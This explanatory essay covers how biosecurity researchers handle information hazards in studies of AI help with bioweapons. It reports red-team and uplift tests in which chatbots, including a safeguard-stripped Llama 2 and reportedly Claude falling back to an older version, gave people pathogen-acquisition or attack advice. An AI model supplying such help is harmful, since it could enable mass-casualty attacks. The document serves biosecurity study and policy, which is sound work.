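# How biosecurity experts weigh the information hazards of studying AI help with bioweapons

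## What is an information hazard, and how can an AI uplift study create one?

Biosecurity researchers work to prevent the misuse of biology. Since 2023, a growing part of their work has concerned AI, particularly whether models such as ChatGPT or Claude make it easier to develop biological weapons. The most direct way to find out is an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. To run one, researchers must set out what an attacker would need to do, watch people attempt it (or something like it), and record where the model helped. Some of the information they produce would also be useful to an attacker. Experts disagree about how worrying this is and what researchers should do with the information.

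### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the actual or potential spread of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition excludes false information, so a chatbot's wrong answer about a virus could do damage without being an information hazard in his sense. He also declined to weigh the harms of knowledge against its benefits, so calling a finding an information hazard doesn't determine whether it should be published.

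Bostrom used "idea hazard" for a general idea that is dangerous because a suitably prepared person can work out the rest, and "data hazard" for dangerous details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish made much the same distinction between people who intend harm but lack the idea and people who know what to make but lack the instructions. They thought a lack of technical know-how had historically been the main obstacle, above all for terrorists and poorly funded programs. But they also worried about ideas, because biosecurity researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated, so the researchers are likely to think of more of them.

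Publicity can cause harm even when it contains no technical detail. Bostrom pointed out that an adversary has countless ways of causing damage to choose from, and that experts who discuss their worst fears in public shorten the search. The risk that publicity draws malicious people to an idea is called an attention hazard, and it makes "it's already on the internet" only a partial defense. This has apparently happened at least once in biology. American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program, according to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*.

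Evidence that something is feasible is also useful to people who want to do it. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb. Once one country had shown that it worked, others could commit resources to copying it with much less doubt. A credible report that beginners using a chatbot had completed some difficult step would also reduce doubt, on a smaller scale, even if it left out everything the chatbot wrote.

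### Why Lewis and colleagues reject a scale from openness to secrecy

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* criticizes the habit of placing each piece of research on a line between scientific freedom and safety. Four of its five authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The fifth, Gigi Gronvall, was at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which has since become one of the main organizations commenting on AI and biosecurity.

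Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and most new findings add a little to what is already public, so nobody can list the purely dangerous facts and keep them secret. The hazard also depends on who the likely adversaries are. A fact that is harmless in the hands of a lone terrorist may be dangerous in those of a rogue state. If the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, researchers can share easily discovered facts freely, since those adversaries already know them or soon will. But if they are many and unskilled, most of them might never reach even an easy insight alone. Uplift studies mostly concern unskilled people, so by this argument, a result being obvious to experts is a weak reason to publish it.

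Secrecy can also backfire. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence. That kept the sequence from potential attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that could have worked on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original finding. Trying to suppress information late also draws attention to it, because everyone learns from a public dispute over its release that it is worth having.

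Lewis and colleagues asked which form of disclosure helps defenders most relative to attackers, rather than how open researchers should be. They advised researchers to predict hazards before starting work, and then to ask how much a result adds to what is widely available. If an attacker needs several pieces of information, the one that is hardest to find is the most dangerous to publish. They wanted uncertainty about a hazard to count in favor of caution, and they concluded from this that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable. An uplift study produces such information, so their principles give a reason to run one as well as to guard its results.

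They also thought technical jargon and unwritten laboratory know-how might protect some published work from misuse, though they warned that this protection could weaken as science became more accessible. That protection is now weaker because language models explain jargon to anyone who asks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) raises the possibility that the models also help pass on the unwritten know-how.

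The best-known precedent for deciding too late is the 2011–2012 dispute over bird flu research. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference that his group had made H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects, contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion by a different method. A board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended against publishing the papers as written, influenza researchers paused such experiments, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls. Journals published both papers in 2012 anyway. Critics said the work gave malicious people a shortcut, while defenders said health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for. Lewis and colleagues judged in 2018 that the argument remained largely unresolved. Gronvall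 has since stressed the downside of restriction. At a 2025 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), she blamed gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 now circulating in birds and cows partly on how hard it has been to do research in the area.

### The parts of an uplift study

At the same workshop, the philosopher Alex John London distinguished between conducting research and disseminating it. An uplift study can be hazardous at both stages. Researchers who study AI help with weapons also risk breaking national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, either by carrying out the study or by publishing it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

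*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI uplift studies, describes their usual design, in which a treatment group has AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access. Without a control group, researchers can't separate the model's contribution from what participants would have found anyway. The early classroom exercise by Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT had this weakness. Publishing a description of the groups reveals very little dangerous information, but running the study creates a hazard because the participants learn from it. If the task is close to real bioweapons work, the treatment group gets practice at extracting dangerous help from a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information about the task. That warning is about spoiled data, but the same conversations would also leak what the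 participants had learned.

The task in an uplift study reveals what the researchers think an attacker would find difficult. In one trial of Anthropic's Claude, which the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Every serious attempt at such a task produces a new document, and the better ones may contain details an attacker lacks. If the task itself is published, a broad description is mainly an attention hazard, while a precise one can give an attacker a new idea.

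Many researchers avoid the problem by using a proxy task, which is harmless but needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include synthesizing pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria. This removes most of the hazard from both stages, but it also weakens the evidence, because someone must then argue that the skills carry over. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, requires scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in its criteria for "material uplift". A harmless laboratory exercise cannot meet that requirement directly. Tasks that more closely resemble a real attack provide stronger evidence, but their documentation is also more dangerous.

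An uplift study can create an information hazard through the answer key that experts write for its graders. In the Claude trial, the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric that covered the main steps. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a milder example, in which experts wrote down what a good answer to each question in an advanced biology test must contain and which scientific errors to look for. This is good marking practice for ordinary biology, but for a weapons-related task the key could be the most hazardous document in the study. A beginner who questions a chatbot gets a mixture of sound and unsound advice and may be unable to tell them apart, and the key would show which is which. The hazard exists as soon as experts write the key, because someone could steal it or pass it on, and using outside graders increases the number of people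 who have seen it. Publishing it in full would supply missing details in their most reliable form.

**Transcripts** record what participants asked and what the model replied. The replies may contain details a reader was missing. The questions can be hazardous too, because they show which approaches got useful answers, and a reader could reuse them. As with the key, running the study creates the file, and publishing it gives it more readers. But transcripts also let researchers see why a model helped or failed to help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based tasks, states that nobody had previously applied qualitative methods for studying conversations with language models to biosecurity-relevant use. Withholding transcripts from everyone would keep other scientists from checking that sort of analysis.

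An uplift study's scores contain no recipe, and they do almost no harm while they stay inside the research team. Once they are public, a large gap between the groups is evidence of feasibility and likely to make headlines. Scores for separate steps are more sensitive than a single total because they show where a model is useful and where an attacker must find other help. Null results can easily mislead, even though they look safer. The 2025 laboratory pilot compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone and was too small to yield statistically significant results, and *LLM Novice Uplift* criticized earlier studies for having only eight to ten participants. If a study of that size uses a dangerous task, it still requires the answer key and produces the transcripts, so it carries most of the hazard of a larger trial but produces much less of the knowledge that might justify it.

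### The unilateralist's curse

Several companies, universities and institutes may hold similar results, and each can publish alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when each member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if everyone means well. Each team estimates the value of publishing, with some error. If publishing is harmful, most teams may see that, but the results still become public if one team overestimates the benefit and publishes.

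If *N* teams decide independently, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly choosing to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. To use invented numbers, suppose ten teams hold a result that ought to stay private, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging this. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. Halving each team's error rate to 5% lowers that only to about 40%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the teams err independently. Teams that share advisers and read the same guidance will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincided completely, the 65% would fall to 10%.

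Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies. Teams can pool their information before deciding. A team that is keener to act than its peers can treat this as a sign that it has made a mistake. Teams can also defer to a vote or an institution, as some scientific journals did when they agreed to screen papers for content prone to misuse. Pooling is awkward in biosecurity because sharing the information may be the act in dispute. The three philosophers also raised a more general objection themselves, that many dissenters in history were right to ignore their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the case for deference is only a presumption that other considerations can outweigh.

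### Why the question is pressing now

In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns non-novel weapons. Earlier that month, in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that a model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. A model would reach the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, if it could substitute for rare expert talent. Anthropic judges that neither model has reached it.

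Judgments of this kind depend heavily on tests with people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case on the higher threshold depended on red-teaming, in which experts and non-experts tried to obtain harmful output from the model. Automated tests are easier to contain, but they measure something narrower. Reflection AI's Beam, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, scored 52% on the text-only part of a virology test on which human experts scored 21.1%. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological weapons risk as limited compared with similar open models, and cautioned that the virology test does not directly show how much the model would improve anyone's laboratory work. An uplift study could show that, and for an open-weight model the result is most useful before release, since nobody can recall the copies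 afterward. The concern also extends beyond tests. In September 2026 CBS News, in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude, the company said, could have supported the development of biological weapons.

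## What did Kevin Esvelt's group test, publish and hold back?

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, has warned for years about the misuse of synthetic biology. He co-founded SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic pandemics and describes his MIT research group as its affiliate. Between 2023 and 2025 he and his colleagues published three small tests of AI models, handling the dangerous material differently each time. The models and the 2023 results are now out of date, but the arguments over what the group withheld are still current.

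### A one-hour class exercise

The first test took place in an MIT course on biosecurity, as Soice, Rocha and colleagues reported in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in the sciences spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and gave advice on obtaining them, mostly without objecting. Soice and colleagues nevertheless concluded that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic.

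They described the exercise as qualitative and not rigorous. They had not registered a plan in advance, repeated their prompts systematically or kept detailed records. They based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour, so they had few transcripts to protect and anyone else had little evidence to check.

The team published because it found the results worrying and wanted others to fix the problem. It judged revealing the vulnerability a "tolerable risk" because none of the accessible pathogens was likely to cause a pandemic even if released. The paper named the pathogens and outlined the chatbots' advice at each stage, which was fairly open by the group's later standards.

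The risk is harder to call "tolerable" when one considers the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. In the same paper, Soice and colleagues estimated that deliberately releasing one of the four pathogens would kill a million people in expectation, even if it had a 5% chance of causing a pandemic and a tenth of its historical fatality rate. So their case for publishing depends on attackers not bothering with a weapon that would probably fail. The group made that argument explicitly in its next paper.

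### The hackathon and its information hazard policy

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023) describes a test of open-weight models. The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, but no virology researchers. The participants pretended to be bioterrorists and had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, a standard one and a "Spicy" one that lacked safeguards, and could also search the web.

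Gopal and colleagues told participants to make their malice obvious. They wanted to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards, and they expected the standard Llama 2 to refuse consistently only when requests were blatantly malicious. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. The standard version refused almost every such request, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help.

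No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. They lost a lot of time to facts and references the model had invented. When the researchers, who already knew the answers, questioned the Spicy version, they got all the key information for one route in under an hour. So part of the beginners' difficulty was knowing what to ask and which answers to believe, and Gopal and colleagues expected better models to reduce it. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were, and they proposed making developers liable for resulting catastrophes.

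They chose the 1918 virus to limit the damage their own study could do. Its descendants still circulate, so most people have some immunity to it. They put the chance that the virus would fail to spread at about 95%, citing conversations with virologists, immunologists and epidemiologists, and thought terrorists were unlikely to invest much in an agent with that chance of failure. They wrote that using an agent that could probably kill millions would have been "recklessly irresponsible".

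Reflection AI chose the same virus for a 20-person trial of its Beam model in 2026, but gave a different reason. It said that scientists had already reconstructed the virus and described it in the literature. Participants had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. However, the trial didn't measure what people could do unaided, so this conclusion rests on how poor most of the plans were.

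Gopal and colleagues also withheld the methods for obtaining the virus. Their choice of virus did not address the risk of revealing knowledge that applies to other viruses. Esvelt had privately mapped several ways to obtain the virus and turned them into a checklist for grading the participants' chat logs. The published figure shows how far participants got, with a bubble for each necessary piece of information and a red pepper for every participant who found it, but the text that would identify the information is blacked out.

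The paper ends with an information hazard policy. Gopal and colleagues chose which model responses to print, and left out the detailed chat logs, to avoid spreading hazards. Readers with "legitimate interests" could ask Esvelt for more logs and would get a case-by-case decision. The policy counts information as hazardous only if it is "not readily available elsewhere", which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. It also has no criteria for a legitimate interest, so a critic could not know in advance whether a request would succeed.

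### The dispute over the evidence

The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn criticized both 2023 papers in *Propaganda or Science*, an essay on whether open-weight models add to the risk of bioterrorism, mainly because neither study had a group using only the internet and so neither could show what the models added. Gopal and colleagues had anticipated this objection in their paper, writing that they did not claim the information was otherwise unattainable, only that models make it easier to understand the information and judge what is feasible. 1a3orn answered that someone could have written the same about Google when it was new, and that a claim about future models needed an argument rather than this experiment.

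Some of Esvelt's colleagues agreed that the study needed a control group. Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio, wrote in *Public Weights?* (2023) that the paper seemed unclear about which of two claims it was making. He thought it showed fairly well that releasing a model's weights lets others remove the safeguards, but he wanted a group without a model to test whether the models of the day already helped people cause a pandemic. He guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17%.

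One of the paper's authors, who posts on the LessWrong forum as a_g, conceded that a search-engine control would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that without one the paper did not establish that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The team had discussed a control beforehand and decided against it, but a_g did not give the reasons. Esvelt also noted the lack of an internet-only control in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), slides for a presentation to California legislators, and said the study's purpose was to assess uncensored models.

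a_g also pointed out that the redactions had made it possible to add a control group later. Since the paper left out most of the route, new participants couldn't simply look up the answers in it. Any hints they did pick up would improve the control group's results and make the models look less useful, so the bias would run against the alarming conclusion. This is a real advantage of withholding details, and one that researchers seldom mention.

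Even with a control group, the redactions would have kept readers from checking one of the study's claims. The team had given the Spicy version of the model extra training on published virology papers, and critics objected that the papers might be the source of any dangerous answers. The team then stated in a revised version of the study that this training had made no appreciable difference. 1a3orn noted that the paper contained no experiment to support the statement. According to a_g, the team had compared how much of the route different versions of the model revealed, but had not yet put the comparison in the manuscript. Readers would have needed the hidden checklist to verify the comparison even if the team had included it.

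Secrecy explains why the team didn't publish the checklist, but it is a poor reason for not having a control group. The team could have published a control group's scores in the same redacted figure, and its members would have learned only what they could find on the open web. The study is decent evidence that safeguards on open-weight models are fragile. Without a control group, though, it fails to measure uplift, and showing the chat logs to a few trusted readers would not have fixed that.

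### A secret with an expiry date

Esvelt's next test used a threat that would soon be public. On December 12, 2024, he and other scientists published a 299-page report on mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells made from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. They warned that such cells could cause lethal infections in many species. Before the report appeared, Esvelt tested whether an AI model could help other biologists reach the same conclusions. He published the results in March 2025 in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025).

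The timing solved much of the disclosure problem. The models had not seen the report in training, so they couldn't repeat its conclusions from memory. Once the report was public, Esvelt could publish his questions and grading rubric, the kind of material he had kept private in 2023. But few threats are scheduled for public disclosure, so most tests like this would have to stay secret indefinitely.

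Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released a mirror version of a common bacterium. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. The group with Claude averaged about 28 out of 100, and the other two averaged about 43. A magazine article from 2010, graded the same way, scored 36. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with only two people in one of them, it is almost no evidence of whether Claude helped or hurt. The study is more useful as evidence that Claude often misled people with a confident error, which they mostly accepted.

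Esvelt then questioned the models himself while trying not to give away the answers. Claude's summary of their conversation scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5 and stuck to its mistakes when he pressed it. From this he proposed four stages through which models might pass for a given threat:

- Stage 1: the model can't reason correctly about the threat, even when the person asking is an expert who already knows about it.
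- Stage 2: it can do so if such an expert guides it.
- Stage 3: it may reveal the threat to an expert who did not know about it.
- Stage 4: it may reveal the threat to someone without relevant skills.

Haiku was at Stage 1 for mirror bacteria and Sonnet at Stage 2. Esvelt hoped that catching a model at Stage 2 would give developers time to add safeguards before a successor reached Stage 3. Testing for Stage 2 is also relatively safe, because the tester already knows the secret and may learn little from the model. But the result is hard to interpret. Esvelt admitted that he couldn't be sure he had avoided giving hints or had helped both models equally. His knowledge also let him steer the conversation away from distractions, so the score of 80 partly reflects his input. Another source of doubt is that he used copies of Sonnet to grade all the answers, including Sonnet's own.

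Esvelt called the experiment a case study. Mirror bacteria are an unusually hard case, since all 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article at first doubted the danger. A model's performance on them may therefore not predict its performance on other threats. Models may also skip stages. If one generation is at Stage 1 and the next is at Stage 3, a test for Stage 2 gives no warning.

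In the paper, Esvelt suggested that developers invite biologists who know of a danger, and have told almost nobody, to red-team new models in an environment that a trusted third party has certified as secure. He acknowledged that recruiting them for every new model and protecting what they typed would be difficult. As an alternative that would take less of their time, he proposed using existing models as "prompters" to explore many lines of conversation with a new one. "Spotter" models, each trained by a biologist to recognize one privately known threat, would then search the transcripts in a secure setting. A match would trigger an alarm and lead to protective measures. He also wanted companies to share ways of mitigating such threats without disclosing the threats themselves.

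The spotters would reduce the number of people who need to read dangerous transcripts. However, a model that can recognize a secret threat must contain some information about it, so the spotter would need guarding too. Someone would also have to decide which biologists' private fears justify building one, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a biologist has found a real danger or made a mistake.

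### The dilemma in the California testimony

On May 27, 2025, Esvelt recommended that California legislators require safety testing with public but "suitably redacted" reports, along with liability and whistleblower protection. His slides showed the kind of redaction he meant. On one, he reported that a model, with skilled prompting, had identified a particularly concerning pandemic threat that was very difficult to find through Google, but he blacked out the threat's name. On another, he reported that a model had designed a new toxin using a biological fact he hadn't known, which he regarded as his first encounter with Stage 3. He didn't disclose the design or the fact.

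This kind of redaction removes the data hazard but leaves an attention hazard, since anyone reading the slides learns that a model can supply a useful answer. Legislators also have to trust him, because the toxin's potency was only expected and nobody in the audience could assess it without the details he withheld.

In the extra slides, he described the same problem with AI companies. The most costly precaution is not to release a model at all, and he thought developers were unlikely to agree to that without strong evidence of catastrophic harm. Providing such evidence, he wrote, "almost certainly requires disclosing method(s) of causing that level of harm". If a biologist keeps quiet, the company may release the model, but disclosing a method means trusting the company's staff and security. The biologist may also have to tell several companies if they are building similar models.

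His group had found a partial way around this for training data. Soice and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that developers remove the publications most relevant to causing mass death, which they estimated at under 1% of PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. A list of those publications would be a convenient guide for an attacker. In the slides, Esvelt explained that his team had surveyed experts to find the relevant topics, showing them only examples that posed few information hazards and inviting them to add what was missing. The team then made a full dataset and smaller, less hazardous versions of it. Many developers have the data, but he did not know whether they use it, and nobody had tested whether it works. A company can learn from this approach which subjects to worry about without learning how to misuse them, but the approach can't persuade a company that doubts there is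 a problem.

### Transcripts for the New York Times

On April 29, 2026, the New York Times published Gabriel Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Esvelt supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the article but held back others that he considered too dangerous to share. He also argued that companies should censor more biological information and give it only to approved users.

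David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, was more guarded. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before release, and the chatbot gave him a detailed plan for an attack, according to the full article reprinted in The Star, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*. He asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics for fear of inspiring an attack. He also declined to identify the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Withholding the chatbot's name mainly protects the company. Relman thought the safeguards it added after his tests were insufficient, but readers can't find out which product he meant.

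The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, which gave a partial check on them because readers couldn't see them. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the chatbots' strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack.

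Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagreed, saying the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its experts had found the Gemini material publicly available and harmless, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act. If the companies are right, there is little reason to keep the transcripts private, and publishing them would let other scientists judge, though none of the companies proposed this in its published replies.

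The article also created a hazard, because it described several of the chatbots' ideas, in general terms, to a very large readership. Esvelt and other scientists worried that such coverage could give attackers a road map, but they cooperated because they hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)*, a University of Virginia newsletter, recommended the investigation, saying it "will (and should) make the rounds".

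Esvelt also tried to persuade people privately. In 2023 he used ChatGPT's instructions to gather the unassembled components of a dangerous pathogen, and a colleague carried them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. He said Anthropic had more recently adjusted Claude's filters to block discussion of a particular agricultural threat. When the newspaper's reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but offered to continue the conversation with an older version, which discussed the threat in detail. Sanderford said the switch was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

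## Should uplift studies be run, and how much should they publish?

Jonas Sandbrink, then a doctoral researcher at Oxford, made an early case for uplift studies in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He called the risks "still largely speculative" and wanted robust evidence on whether language models were already making biological weapons easier to develop. He thought carefully designed studies comparing AI with the internet would be particularly important.

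Sandbrink also asked whether AI can supply tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. He expected AI assistants to do little for physical skills such as handling a pipette, but thought they might supply undocumented tweaks to a procedure or combine knowledge from several fields. Written tests of a model can't measure whether it supplies tacit knowledge, so researchers have to watch people work in a laboratory.

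The same paper contains a reason to be careful with the results. Sandbrink warned that if AI makes a laboratory feat seem more achievable, more people may attempt it, which raises the risk that one of them succeeds. He was writing about the AI tools themselves, but publicity about uplift could plausibly have the same effect. As an invented example, if ten groups each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If an alarming headline prompts ten more equally capable groups to try, that chance rises to about 18%, even though AI has made nobody more capable. The effect would depend on the headline, though, since news that most beginners failed might put people off.

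### A trial designed to be harmless

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working alone on five tasks that together model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind. The researchers gave 77 participants access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone.

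Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. These results suggest a modest benefit from models that are now more than a year old. The team cautioned against using them as an estimate of the worst case.

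Perhaps the best argument for running the trial is that policymakers would otherwise have relied on predictions like the ones people made about its results, which were badly wrong. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The experts consulted beforehand underestimated how many beginners could keep cells alive in culture, a task they had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

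Hong and colleagues designed their study to avoid creating most of the hazardous material such a trial could produce. They used harmless materials and made the tasks "chemically and biologically discontinuous", so nobody handled a dangerous pathogen, and completing all five tasks would not produce one. Participants received goals but no instructions. The staff judged success mostly with laboratory instruments and DNA sequencing, so they didn't need an expert answer key explaining how to make a weapon. The transcripts are also much less sensitive than those of a trial about a real attack, because participants asked about ordinary laboratory work.

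Hong and colleagues also took outside advice on disclosure from a board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication. Its members included Jens Kuhn, who later reviewed chatbot transcripts for the New York Times. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The funders had no authority over the trial's design, but the decision to publish would have looked more independent without their representatives on the board.

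The team published its preregistration, analysis plan and code, along with results for each task and each intermediate step. The data availability statement doesn't list the participants' chat logs, and Hong and colleagues don't explain why in the main text. They also don't set out an information hazard policy there, whereas Gopal and colleagues did for their hackathon. They had less need of one because their tasks were so harmless, but other researchers would benefit from knowing what the board considered and whether it asked for anything to be removed.

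### What a proxy task cannot show

The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The team simplified some of the tasks, and participants worked on them separately without ever combining them into a single project. A harmless virus may also be easier or harder to work with than a dangerous one. Proxy tasks also can't test a model's safeguards, since requests about routine biology are unlikely to trigger a refusal. This trial ran with the safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, switched off.

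The participants were beginners. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The results also depend on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5% to over 17%, but it made no clear difference on a virology test that required long written answers. Someone who read only that study would be much more worried than someone who read only the laboratory trial.

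Researchers can cover more of an attack by asking participants to plan one on paper. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights did this for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They gave each participant an attacker's life story, a weapon and a target, and asked for a plan that ran from getting resources to evading defenses. The trial covered stages that Hong and colleagues had to leave out, but it also produced attack plans that someone has to guard, and experts sometimes rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's. The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

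Written plans are also weaker evidence of real capability than they appear to be. In the trial of its Beam model, Reflection AI had experts list and weight 14 things that a successful plan should contain. It acknowledged that the exercise did not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting, access to equipment or whether the plans would work. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered paper exercises a highly dubious stand-in for a real attack. If they are right, a paper trial about a dangerous agent creates most of the hazard but does not test the hands-on work, which has most often been thought to stop beginners.

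That makes harmless laboratory trials the better choice when there is time for them, but often there isn't. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the Cambridge trial, and a company deciding whether to release a model may want an answer sooner than that. For this reason, paper exercises will probably remain common, and deciding what to publish about them will remain harder than it is for laboratory trials.

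### Eleven experts on secrecy

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, an undated collection from a career-advice organization, gives eleven biosecurity experts' views on handling information hazards. The experts, all at least mid-career, work in government, foundations, universities and companies. 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established, so the number holding each view is weak evidence of how common that view is in the field. The interviews took place almost a year before publication, so some of the experts may have changed their minds. The questions were about biosecurity in general, so applying the answers to uplift studies requires some inference.

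Four of the eleven experts thought there was too much secrecy. Expert 3 had found it hard even to define the problem they were supposed to solve, because colleagues wouldn't describe it. Expert 3 thought secrecy leads people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and keeps out newcomers who could help. Expert 7 said a few people had gained a great deal of power in biosecurity by invoking information hazards. Expert 7 found their reasoning on other subjects, where it could be checked, too unreliable to justify that much trust, but still keeps the secrets to be cooperative.

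Expert 5 worried more about exciting stories than about technical facts. The expert argued that dangerous people are drawn to claims that someone could build a devastating weapon in a garage in two months, but not to honest accounts of the cost, delays and likelihood of getting caught. This reasoning supports publishing results like those of Hong and colleagues prominently, and not publicizing a model's single most alarming answer without saying how often people fail.

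Expert 9 favored publicizing a weakness when fixing it requires political action. They argued that adversaries who could exploit a new finding can probably read the literature already, and that people without the skills will find it very hard to use. But if an uplift study finds that an AI model lets unskilled people use information that would once have been useless to them, the second reason is weaker, and so is the case for publishing the details.

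Three experts stressed caution more. Expert 11 was the most restrictive and would make information public only when absolutely necessary to reach the intended audience. They worried particularly about attention hazards and, like Bostrom, used the atomic bomb as an example. Expert 10 asks whether sharing something is necessary to inspire action, and whether the recipient has the power to act and can be discreet. Expert 8 was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it, but also complained that worries about information hazards had stopped people from discussing important issues.

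Experts 1 and 6 would adjust the detail to the audience. Expert 1 wanted to talk about threats to win support for biodefense, without giving recipes or very specific ideas. Expert 6 might give national security professionals a factual and detailed account, give other biosecurity researchers a more generic one, and avoid discussing misuse with the general public. Researchers running an uplift study can follow most of this advice, for example by sharing the transcripts with only a small group and the scores with the field. But they can't easily avoid discussing misuse with the public, because a public report has to mention it to explain what the study was for.

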